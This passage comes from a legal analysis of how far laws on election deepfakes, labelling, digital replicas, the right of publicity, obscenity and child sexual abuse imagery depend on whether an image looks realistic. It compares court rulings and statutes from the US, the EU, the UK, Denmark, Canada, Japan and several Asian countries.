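Mendez made the block permanent in August 2025 in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). California had argued that the law did not cover parody, because parody does not purport to be an authentic record. Mendez disagreed, because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. The state itself had said earlier that a voter might believe the Harris video. When Mendez later asked whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position, and Mendez treated this as evidence that the law was too vague.

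He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. The state's evidence included robocalls that imitated Joe Biden and urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the polls. But he found the law was not narrowly drawn. Anyone who received the content could sue, even if it had harmed nobody. California could instead have limited the law to falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or to speech that actually caused intimidation or interference. It could also have relied on defamation law and fact-checking.

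AB 2839 failed in court even though it had a realism requirement. Its main faults were its focus on political speech, its reliance on speculative harm and its broad right to sue. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has none of these in the same form, so the ruling is probably weak evidence of whether that law is constitutional.

Hawaii's law failed for similar reasons in January 2026, when Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the satirical website The Babylon Bee and a local activist, Dawn O'Brien. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute over alternatives to a ban. The state's expert argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to work, and the plaintiffs' expert replied that written falsehoods do too. Both thought better media literacy would help, but the state's expert objected mainly that it would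 need more resources than a ban. Park held that the government may not restrict speech just because doing so is more efficient.

O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated pictures of the governor holding signs with slogans such as "Satire and parody require labels". Park found that these would "easily" meet the reasonable-viewer test because they looked remarkably like him. This reasoning is weak, since a picture can closely resemble a person without persuading anyone that the event happened. The weakness mattered less at that stage because, to challenge the law, O'Brien only had to show that it arguably covered her posts.

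A Montana case concerned smaller alterations. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to candidates' photographs on its flyers. Edits like these mislead voters about a candidate's opinions more than about any event. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reported that state law prohibits using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position in campaign advertisements. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violated the First Amendment and blocked the state from enforcing it against the committee and its treasurer. Both her order and the California one protect only the plaintiffs.

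Minnesota's law remains in force, but no court has upheld it on its merits. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block it because one challenger had waited too long and another, Kohls, lacked standing, meaning he had not shown that the law threatened him (Moreno (2026), in *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*). A separate challenge by X Corp. had the same problem in December 2025, when a judge denied its early motion for a ruling.

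California's companion law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block or remove deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down without deciding the free-speech question. He relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. California has appealed.

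### Labelling rules in India, China and South Korea

Three Asian countries impose labelling duties that extend well beyond elections. India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The table paraphrases their tests for requiring a visible label.

| | Realism test | Must the person be real? |
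|---|---|---|
| India | Appears real, and viewers are likely to find the person or event indistinguishable from a natural person or real event | Apparently not |
| China | Comes from a listed type of service, such as face generation or voice imitation, that may confuse or mislead the public | No |
| South Korea | Is difficult to distinguish from reality | No |

India's wording resembles the strict "indistinguishable" test in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it also covers anything that viewers are likely to perceive that way. China separately requires a hidden label in the file data of AI-generated content, whether or not the content looks realistic. The cartoon of the invented politician would need that hidden label, although it might not need a visible one.

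### Does a visible label defeat the test?

In the EU, a label fulfils the duty to disclose but should not change whether the image is a deep fake. Otherwise the rule would be circular, since a labelled image would no longer deceive anyone and so would not need its label. The European Commission says people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. A label does not legalise content that other laws forbid, such as misleading advertising or NCII.

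The EU disclosure duty is lighter for satire. The disclosure must not spoil the work, but the satire must be evident to the audience. If a piece is also meant to inform, the ordinary labelling rule applies. Labelling is also the way to comply with the Asian rules, and South Korea lets artistic works carry a less intrusive label.

Hawaii's law made a disclaimer in a prescribed form a complete defence. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay visible throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. California offered a similar defence for satire, but not for most other political speech, so a campaign group that labelled a serious deepfake could still have broken the law. Both courts held that requiring these disclaimers unconstitutionally forced people to speak. Mendez wrote that a compulsory label on satire would "kill the joke" and noted that the required text would often have filled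 the whole screen. His objection does not apply to voluntary labels, such as the one Kohls had used.

Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports that the district court found Minnesota's statute did not cover Kohls's videos because he had voluntarily labeled them "parody" when he uploaded them. But Elon Musk had reposted the Harris video without that label, and the court held that a Minnesota legislator who had shared his post did have standing to challenge the law. Someone who shares an unlabeled copy of a parody can therefore risk prosecution even if the maker's labeled original is lawful.

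## Can a likeness be protected when the image is not realistic?

A likeness can be protected in some places and for some uses even when the image is not realistic. American courts have let people sue over a robot in a wig, a charcoal drawing and characters in a video game, none of which would be mistaken for a photograph. The claims rest on the right of publicity, which gives people control over the commercial use of their identity. This right is mostly state law, so its scope varies, but courts usually ask whether the audience would recognise the person.

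Since 2020, legislators have been writing separate rules for "digital replicas", meaning computer-made imitations of a person's face or voice. Most of these rules cover only realistic imitations, but they can apply to films, songs and online posts that don't advertise anything. The right of publicity, by contrast, covers many kinds of resemblance but mainly commercial uses.

### Recognition without a realistic image

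In 1985 Ford ran television commercials featuring hit songs from the 1970s. Its advertising agency asked Bette Midler to perform one of hers, and her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backup singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

*Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988) is the leading case on imitated voices. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that California's likeness statute did not help Bette Midler, because the voice in the commercial belonged to another singer, Ula Hedwig. But the court let Midler sue under the common law, which courts develop case by case. It limited its holding to deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Midler won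 $400,000 from the advertising agency, and the Supreme Court let the judgment stand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992).

The imitation in Midler's case was realistic enough that friends of Hedwig who heard the commercial thought Midler was singing. The Ninth Circuit's *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1992) separates recognition from realism. Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a picture of a robot in a blonde wig, a gown and large jewellery, standing beside the letter board from the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The caption joked that the show would still be running in 2012. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the real show, had not agreed to the advertisement and was not paid.

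The judges agreed with Samsung that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under the California statute, but they held that the common-law right protects a person's identity however an advertiser evokes it. Many blonde women wear gowns, but only White did so while turning letters on that set. A jury awarded her $403,000 in 1994, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*.

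White also claimed false endorsement under federal trademark law, which requires a likelihood of confusion. The judges noted that the figure was "quite clearly a robot", but they thought a jury could find confusion because Samsung had paid the other celebrities in the same series of advertisements. Viewers could therefore recognize that the picture showed a robot and still wrongly believe that White had endorsed Samsung. Laws that test only whether an image looks authentic do not cover this kind of deception.

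*Wendt v. Host International* (1997) extended the statutory right to figures that merely resembled someone. Host ran airport bars modelled on the television comedy *Cheers* and put two animatronic customers in them. George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played the regulars Norm and Cliff, sued. The trial judge compared the robots with the actors, saw almost no similarity and dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision, holding that a likeness need not be identical or photographic and that a jury should judge the resemblance. Host had licensed the characters from Paramount, but the licence did not cover the actors' own features.

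### Drawings and video games

Artists and game makers have a stronger free-speech defence than advertisers. California's Supreme Court set out the main test for that defence in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold prints and T-shirts of the drawing. Comedy III, which owned the dead comedians' publicity rights, sued him for the profits.

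The court borrowed the idea of transformative use from copyright law. A work is transformative if the artist uses the likeness as raw material for something of their own rather than as the "very sum and substance" of the work. The judges found Saderup's drawing too literal to qualify and upheld an award of $75,000 plus legal fees. They suggested that Andy Warhol's celebrity silkscreens might qualify, because Warhol used distortion and context to comment on fame.

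Realism matters differently under the *Comedy III* test than in deepfake law. A deepfake statute would not cover a charcoal drawing, but in *Comedy III* the faithfulness of Saderup's drawing counted against him because it left little room for his own contribution.

Two appeals courts applied the test in 2013 to Electronic Arts' *NCAA Football* games, which left out college players' names but reproduced many of their other characteristics. Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers quarterback, recognised himself in an avatar with his shirt number, height, weight, home state and wristband. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts*, the Third Circuit held that the avatar was not transformative, because it played football for Rutgers, as Hart himself had done. Users could change the avatar's appearance, but the judges gave this little weight because otherwise a company could copy anyone and escape liability by adding an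 editing tool.

The Ninth Circuit reached the same result two months later in a case brought by Sam Keller, another former quarterback. Each court split two to one. The dissenting judges would have assessed the whole game, including its stadiums, commentary and storylines, rather than one avatar. Their approach would protect far more games and films, since almost any large work contains plenty of original material. But it would also let a company copy hundreds of people's likenesses if it added enough other material.

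A game character must still be recognisable as a particular person to count as that person's likeness. In *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive* (2018), the actress Lindsay Lohan objected to a character called Lacey Jonas in *Grand Theft Auto V*, and to two promotional pictures of a young blonde woman. New York's highest court accepted that an avatar could be a "portrait" under the state's privacy statute. But it held that Lohan was not recognisable in the character or the pictures, which it described as "indistinct, satirical representations" of a modern, beach-going young woman.

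Lohan and White relied on similar clues, such as hair, clothing and a pose. White won because the game-show set narrowed the possibilities to one person. New York law also protects specific attributes that it lists, whereas California's common law protects identity in general.

Under these precedents, the cartoon of the real politician taking a bribe would probably be safe as an editorial drawing, because the bribe is the artist's own comment. A plain cartoon portrait of the same politician on a mug is riskier, even though it is less offensive and no more realistic.

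### Digital replica laws in the United States

In July 2024 the US Copyright Office published a report on digital replicas and recommended a new federal right for everyone, famous or not. The right would also cover non-commercial uses, but it would apply only to distribution, so a person who made a replica and kept it private would not be liable. The office advised against protecting artistic style. The table compares the office's definition of a digital replica with those in several statutes and one bill.

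| | Words on realism | Words on recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright Office, 2024 | "realistically but falsely depict" | "an individual" |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act, 2024 | None | For a voice, "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual" |
| California AB 2602 and AB 1836, 2024 | "highly realistic" | "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual" |
| New York law on dead performers, as passed in 2020 | "so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe it is a performance" by the person | "and no other individual" |
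| NO FAKES Act, 2025 text | "highly realistic" | "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual" |

Tennessee's Act is closer to the older cases than to the other laws in the table. It covers simulations of a person's voice as well as the actual voice, whereas Midler's statutory claim failed because the voice used was an imitator's. It also makes companies liable for supplying tools whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses or voices. A crude imitation could violate the Act if listeners readily identified the singer, although uses that the First Amendment protects are exempt.

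California's two statutes have narrower purposes. AB 2602 makes certain contract terms unenforceable if they let a studio replace a performer's work with a replica but don't describe the intended uses. AB 1836 protects dead celebrities and exempts satire, parody and criticism. Living Californians still rely mainly on the rights at issue in *Midler* and *White*.

The test in New York's 2020 wording is whether a viewer would believe that a dead person had performed. This creates an odd problem, because an informed viewer of a new film knows that an actor who died decades ago cannot have appeared in it. A court would presumably ignore that knowledge and consider whether the performance looked like the actor's own. The phrase "highly realistic" avoids the problem because it describes the replica, not the viewer's beliefs.

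Because these definitions treat voice and appearance separately, an animated film can contain a digital replica even if every frame is a drawing. If the cartoon politician spoke in a convincing clone of the real politician's voice, the soundtrack could pass the "highly realistic" test even though the picture would fail it.

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right of the kind the Copyright Office recommended, with exceptions for news, documentary, criticism, satire and parody. Platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The committee voted unanimously on 18 June to advance the bill (Siler, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Congress had still not passed the bill on 21 November, when Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, urged it to do so (Galindo,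 *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of replicas. The removal duty makes this objection stronger than the definition alone would. An exception for parody protects a satirist in court, but a platform that receives a complaint may find it easier to delete a video than to decide whether it is parody.

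### Denmark's bill on realistic imitations

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 that would ban sharing lifelike digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without their consent. She hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). A 2025 draft of the plan set a start date of 31 March 2026, and a later *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* moved it to 1 July.

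*Proposal for Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025) treats an imitation as realistic only if people could confuse it with an actual representation of the person. In the draft's notes, the culture ministry says a fictional character based on a real person may still pose enough risk of confusion for the law to apply if it has discreet fangs or elf ears, but probably not if it has neon green skin and pink eyes. The draft also excludes imitations set in a recognisable fantasy world and drawn or painted portraits, however lifelike.

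Most of the American claims would therefore fail under the Danish draft. Nobody could confuse Saderup's charcoal drawing with reality, and Samsung's robot is plainly a machine. Hedwig's singing could cause confusion, but the draft covers only digitally generated imitations. An AI clone of Midler's voice would be covered, because the ministry says a characteristic voice can be protected on its own.

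The draft goes further than the right of publicity in other respects. It applies to everyone, including foreigners, and to non-commercial sharing. It does not require intent or impropriety, and protection lasts for 50 years after the person's death. Victims would use the civil courts, since sharing an ordinary imitation would not be a crime under the new section. The ministry's main aim is to give people a clear legal basis to ask platforms to remove imitations.

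An imitation expressly labelled as digitally generated also falls outside the draft, because the label removes the risk of confusion. As with sexual deepfakes, though, the depicted person may still object to a labelled imitation. Stampe told B.T. that somebody had turned one of her own pictures into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found this intrusive even if the video ended with the word "satire". Under the 2025 draft, a sufficiently clear label might have left her without a claim.

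The draft also exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of the powerful, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously threaten other people's rights or significant interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes much the same exception in the October bill. In *Spørgsmål 29*, the Danish parliament's culture committee (Kulturudvalget) asked the minister to respond to the think tank Justitia, which had warned that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". Stampe has since said that the courts will have to decide when satire is only an excuse. *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (Karttunen, 2026) describes a wider EU debate over whether copyright law is the right place for such protection, and whether Europe needs new rights at all.

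### Cloned voices in court

Recent voice cases have mostly relied on older laws. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that sells AI-generated voices. They had recorded scripts for anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr. The actors say the clients promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests, and that Lovo then sold clones of the actors' voices under invented names.

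In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the trademark claims and the claim that the clones infringed copyright in the recordings. Copyright in a recording does not stop someone from producing new sounds that imitate the same voice. But the judge let the actors proceed with claims under New York's privacy statute, which covers commercial use of a living person's voice, and under its consumer-protection laws. Neither actor was a celebrity, so they would have struggled under *Midler*, which requires a widely known voice.

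A Berlin court reached a similar result in August 2025. A YouTube creator had used an AI imitation of Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, in two political videos. The court ordered the creator to pay €4,000, the estimated price of a licence. It rejected his satire defence because the videos did not satirise Lehmann and viewers could think Lehmann had agreed to narrate them.

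The question is harder when a company hires a human actor who happens to sound like someone else. In January 2026 David Greene, a former presenter of the American radio programme *Morning Edition*, sued Google over the male voice in its NotebookLM podcasts. Google says the voice comes from a paid actor. If that is true, similarity alone should not be enough under *Midler*, because the Ninth Circuit required deliberate imitation. A wider rule would let the first famous person with a particular kind of voice stop people who sound similar from earning a living with their own voices.

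### Commercial identity and caricature

The best argument for protecting unrealistic likenesses is that their commercial value comes from recognition. An advertiser who wants a singer's fame without paying her fee gains almost as much from a good caricature as from a photograph. The *CariGANs* study showed how recognisable such drawings can be. The majority in *White* also warned that any fixed list of protected features would encourage advertisers to look for features it left out. The most famous people would lose the most, since they are the easiest to evoke without a name or a face.

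Judge Alex Kozinski wrote the main reply to *White* when the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case. He wrote that the joke worked only because the hostess was a robot, so nobody could have thought the picture showed White. In his view, the ruling made it "a tort for advertisers to remind the public of a celebrity". Caricature also depends on reminding people of someone, so if evoking a person is enough for liability, a cartoonist may need permission from the person they want to mock.

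The majority had tried to limit this risk by distinguishing Samsung's advertisement from non-commercial parody, such as the mock advertisement in *Falwell*, which it called "the difference between fun and profit". But plenty of satire is sold for profit, including magazines, films and *Grand Theft Auto*. People who sell satire then have to rely on the transformative-use test, which divided the judges in both football cases. Artists selling prints often can't afford to litigate that question, though a large game company can.

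The wider test is easiest to defend for advertisements, because an advertiser can pay for a licence or choose another image. It is much harder to defend for expression in general, where the realism requirement in most digital replica laws gives caricature some protection. An image generator usually cannot determine which use a customer intends, because the same cartoon of the politician could illustrate an editorial or advertise beer.

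## Why do obscenity and child abuse image laws reach unrealistic pictures?

Obscenity laws cover unrealistic pictures because they restrict sexual material for what it depicts and for its lack of serious value, regardless of its style. Laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) originally addressed the abuse of real children in photographs and films. Many legislatures have since extended them to invented children, and some to drawings, because they believe such pictures encourage abuse or find them intolerable in themselves.

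Countries differ in which unrealistic pictures they ban. Canada bans possession of some cartoons that are legal to own in Japan. US federal law excludes drawings from its definition of CSAM but explicitly covers them in a separate offence, and summaries of the law often confuse the two.

### The Miller test

Chief Justice Warren Burger (1973), in *Miller v. California*, set out the American test for obscenity, a category of sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect. A work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

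- An average person would judge, by the standards of the community, that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
- It shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the law in question defines that conduct specifically.
- Taken as a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

None of these conditions concerns style. Miller had mailed unsolicited advertising brochures that contained drawings as well as other pictures. California's statute at the time also covered statues and printed text. Because obscenity can include a novel, a realism requirement would make little sense.

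Burger described the state's interest as protecting unwilling recipients from offence and keeping the material away from children. A drawing can offend a recipient or reach a child as easily as a photograph. The test does not require realism, though realism may still influence a jury, since some jurors will find a photograph more offensive than a sketch of the same thing.

Value depends on the whole work. Burger gave the example of medical textbooks, which legitimately need graphic illustrations of anatomy. He also repeated an earlier warning that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf does not redeem an otherwise obscene book. Software that checks one image without its context therefore lacks much of what a jury would consider. The four test images are easy by comparison because bribery is not sexual conduct, so none of them could be obscene.

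Obscenity law also has an exception for the home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material there. The exception does not cover selling, importing or transporting it.

### Real children and invented ones

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court treated CSAM as its own category, which states may ban even if it is not obscene. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reviewed the Court's reasons in an August 2026 opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The Court reasoned that making the material abuses a child, that its circulation adds to the harm because it is a permanent record, and that sales give people a motive to produce more. The Court also thought such material had very little value.

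Almost all of this reasoning depends on a real child. The *Ferber* court suggested that a filmmaker who needed such a scene could use an adult who looked younger, so it treated simulation as a lawful alternative. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court also let states punish possession at home, reasoning that destroying the market would protect children from producers.

In 1996 Congress moved away from this reasoning by extending the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor", as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft, Attorney General, et al. v. Free Speech Coalition et al* (2002). The new definition covered computer-generated images of children and did not require obscenity. The Court struck it down because *Ferber* concerned how the material was made, and nobody abuses a child to make a wholly invented image.

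The government had offered four other reasons, and the Court rejected each of them:

- Offenders could use the images to seduce children. The Court answered that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because children might see it.
- The images could encourage viewers to commit abuse. The Court found only a remote connection between the two.
- A ban would help eliminate the market for real CSAM. The Court found this implausible, since producers would hardly risk prosecution for abusing children if invented images sold as well.
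- Prosecutors could not tell invented images from real ones. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

### What Congress enacted in 2003

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which rewrote the definition of CSAM and created a new obscenity offence. Only the new offence is limited to obscene depictions, though Mai and colleagues summarise the Act as limiting the whole ban on synthetic CSAM in this way.

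The rewritten definition is in section 2256 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* gives three alternatives, none of which requires obscenity:

- Someone used a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct to produce the image.
- The image is digital or computer-generated, and it either shows a minor engaging in such conduct or is "indistinguishable" from an image that does.
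- Someone created or altered the image so that an "identifiable minor" appears to be engaging in such conduct.

"Indistinguishable" here means virtually indistinguishable, so that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the image shows an actual minor. This test is looser than the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which does not add "virtually", so a small visual error should matter less here. The definition expressly excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

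The word narrows the 1996 test but does not solve the problem the Court identified. A convincing picture of an invented child still involves no child, and *Ashcroft* held that resemblance to unlawful material is not enough to justify a ban. Congress partly addressed this in section 2252A, which lets many defendants avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor. That defence is unavailable if the image shows an identifiable minor.

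A minor can be "identifiable" by much the same features as in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and prosecutors do not have to prove who the child is. The exclusion for drawings applies to the term "indistinguishable", which this part of the definition does not use. A lifelike drawing of a real child might therefore qualify, although the image must make the child "appear" to take part.

The new offence, section 1466A, covers visual depictions "of any kind", including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Under the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, the child need not exist. The penalties are those in the CSAM provisions, so cartoons do not have a lighter sentencing range.

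Under section 1466A, prosecutors can prove either that a picture shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene, or that it shows one of a shorter list of acts and lacks serious value. The second option does not require them to prove the rest of the Miller test for obscenity. This makes it constitutionally weaker, because the picture loses First Amendment protection by being obscene. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal judge in Iowa struck down the second option for this reason.

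In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld an obscenity conviction for receiving anime images, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the child is real or fictional. Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the case in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, describing the picture as a hand-drawn cartoon with "no real or real looking person" in it. The argument is a natural one after *Ashcroft*, but the provision used against Seaton requires obscenity, unlike the law in that case.

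### Altered photographs of real children

In *Ashcroft*, the Court did not rule on sexual images made by altering innocent photographs of real children, because nobody had challenged the provision that covered them. It did observe that such pictures affect the interests of real children and are in that sense closer to those in *Ferber*.

Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions for these images, for different reasons. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment does not protect such images, because they harm the reputation and emotional well-being of the child whose face appears. The Fifth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Mecham* (2020). In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit doubted that the images belonged to the unprotected category, because no minor had taken part in sexual conduct. It still upheld the conviction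 because the government had a compelling interest in protecting the child and no less restrictive way to do so.

New Hampshire's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion about possession in *State v. Zidel* (2008), reasoning that a person who merely keeps such an image does no demonstrable harm to the child depicted. The Law Commission had similar doubts about punishing people who make sexual deepfakes of adults and keep them private. If the wrong is damage to reputation, it mostly begins when someone else sees the image, whereas the sexual use of a child's identity is complete once the image exists.

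These rulings matter more for AI than the better-known cases on invented children. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* notes that most of the federal AI prosecutions its author had seen involved altered images of real children. In those cases, prosecutors can rely on the child being identifiable and do not need to prove obscenity.

### United States v. Anderegg

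Steven Anderegg's case tests which charges prosecutors can bring when they cannot link the images to a real child. They allege that he used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make photorealistic CSAM and sent some of it to a minor through Instagram. The government concedes that the images do not depict an actual child and cannot be linked to one. It charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images under section 1466A, and with transferring obscene material to a minor.

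The district court dismissed the possession charge in 2025 and kept the other three. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal, holding that *Stanley* protects possession of obscene material at home even when it depicts invented children.

The government argued that the case differed from *Stanley* because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges answered that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* concerned pornography showing adults, but the judges read it as a decision about the home, regardless of what the obscene material depicted.

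Prosecutors then relied on much the same arguments that had failed in *Ashcroft*. The Supreme Court had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between invented images and abuse, but the government offered no new evidence of one. The Seventh Circuit looked for evidence itself and found the research inconclusive. A Sentencing Commission study reported that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. But that figure covers only convicted offenders and does not show that the images caused their conduct. An earlier commission report said most research suggests that viewing CSAM does not by itself cause people to commit sexual offences.

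The ruling does not protect sharing, and the production charge against Anderegg remains. A person who generates an image has usually produced it as well as possessed it, so prosecutors can often bring another charge. The ruling helps most when someone is found with such an image at home and prosecutors cannot show that they made, received or shared it.

*Seaton* and *Anderegg* show how little realism matters under section 1466A. Seaton's conviction over stylised pictures stood because he had received them, while Anderegg defeated one charge over photorealistic pictures because it concerned only what he kept at home.

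In a separate opinion, two of the three Seventh Circuit judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance. They recalled that Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2002 that the government might one day have a compelling interest in restricting a narrow class of lawful images, if technology made the laws on real CSAM unenforceable. They also raised an argument the government had not made, that demand for generated images might create demand for real ones to train on, since researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, likewise writes that the decision shows that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

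### England and Wales: two laws divided by realism

England and Wales ban both realistic and unrealistic images of child abuse but treat them differently. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Mai and colleagues explain that photorealistic AI images fall under the Act as pseudo-photographs. The maximum sentence is ten years for making or distributing either kind of image, and five years for possession under a separate statute.

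The child in a pseudo-photograph need not exist. The image counts as showing a child if it gives the predominant impression of a child, even if some physical features are an adult's. The rule therefore relies on apparent age, and juries and age-estimation software may disagree about borderline figures.

Unrealistic images fall under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. Mai and colleagues list cartoons, illustrations, animations and non-realistic AI images as examples. The maximum sentence is three years. The threshold is higher than for indecent photographs, which need only offend ordinary standards of propriety. A prohibited image must be pornographic, be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and have content that the statute lists.

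Realism therefore decides how serious the offence is, but an unrealistic image can still be illegal. One exception is that, since 2008, the photograph law has also covered tracings and other images derived from a photograph or pseudo-photograph. A cartoon that AI software produces from an indecent photograph could thus fall under the more serious offence, even though no viewer would mistake it for a photograph.

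Parliament chose a stricter realism test for extreme pornography, which mostly concerns adults, than for sexual images of children. Section 63 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 bans possession of an image only if it portrays a listed act in an explicit and realistic way and a reasonable person would think the people or animals shown are real. A cartoon of the same act is outside this offence, although publishing it might still break general obscenity law. Both the extreme pornography law and the child image law can cover invented people, so identity cannot explain the difference. The difference suggests that Parliament saw a distinct wrong in sexual pictures of children, whatever their style.

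The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove CSAM, has counted how many AI images fall under each of the two child-image laws. In October 2023 it reported on 11,108 AI images that its analysts had selected from a single dark-web forum. They classed 2,562 as criminal pseudo-photographs and 416 as prohibited images. About 86% of the criminal images were therefore realistic enough to fall under the law on photographs.

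That count covers one forum, and image generators have improved since, so the realistic share is probably higher now. Mai and colleagues cite the foundation's finding that AI-generated CSAM videos increased by 26,385% between 2024 and 2025. The percentage is so large partly because the foundation had found only 13 such videos in 2024, and it does not measure how many of the new ones looked real.

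The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the law to programs and services made with the intention of creating CSAM, but not to those that are merely capable of creating it. It also allows the government to authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce such images. Mai and colleagues found no equivalent exemption in the United States, where a developer who tests a safeguard may risk committing the offence it is meant to prevent.

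### Germany, Canada, Japan and the European texts

Section 184b of the German Criminal Code punishes possession of child abuse material only if the material reproduces an actual or realistic event. It punishes distribution to the public even when the material is plainly fictional, though with a lower sentencing range. A person can therefore lawfully keep an unrealistic drawing that would be illegal to publish.

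In Canada, even possessing an unrealistic picture can be a crime. Section 163.1 of the Criminal Code covers sexual images of a person who is, or is depicted as being, under 18. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that "person" includes imaginary people, but it created an exception for works that someone makes alone and keeps entirely for private use. Parliament also allows a defence for legitimate purposes such as art, education and medicine, if the material poses no undue risk to children.

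Japan's 1999 child pornography law requires a real child, so it does not cover manga or anime of invented children. Legislators left these out again when they banned possession in 2014. The law can still apply to images that aren't photographs, and in 2020 Japan's Supreme Court upheld a conviction for computer graphics based on photographs of a real girl. Japan's general obscenity law also covers drawings, and courts have punished the publisher of an explicit manga about adults.

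European agreements set minimum rules but leave countries some choice over realistic images. Directive 2011/93/EU covers depictions of real children and of people who appear to be children, as well as "realistic images" of a child. It lets member states exempt realistic images that someone makes and keeps solely for private use, provided that they were made without real CSAM and there is no risk of distribution. The Council of Europe's 2001 Cybercrime Convention also covers "realistic images" but lets countries opt out of that part. The Council's 2007 Lanzarote Convention lets countries exempt the production and possession of realistic images of a child who does not exist.

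The EU's new ban on AI systems that generate CSAM uses the 2011 directive's definition, which covers invented children only in "realistic images". A cartoon generator could therefore fall outside the ban even if its output were still criminal in a member state with a wider law.

| | Must the image look real? | Must the child be real? | Does the law cover drawings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 2256, "indistinguishable" images | Yes | No | No |
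| US, section 2256, "identifiable minor" | Not expressly | Yes | Unclear |
| US, section 1466A | No | No | Yes |
| England and Wales, pseudo-photographs | Yes | No | Only if derived from a photograph or pseudo-photograph |
| England and Wales, prohibited images | No | No | Yes |
| Germany, possession | Yes | No | Only if realistic |
| Germany, distribution to the public | No | No | Yes |
| Canada | No | No | Yes |
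| Japan, child pornography law | Not expressly | Yes | Not if the child is invented |
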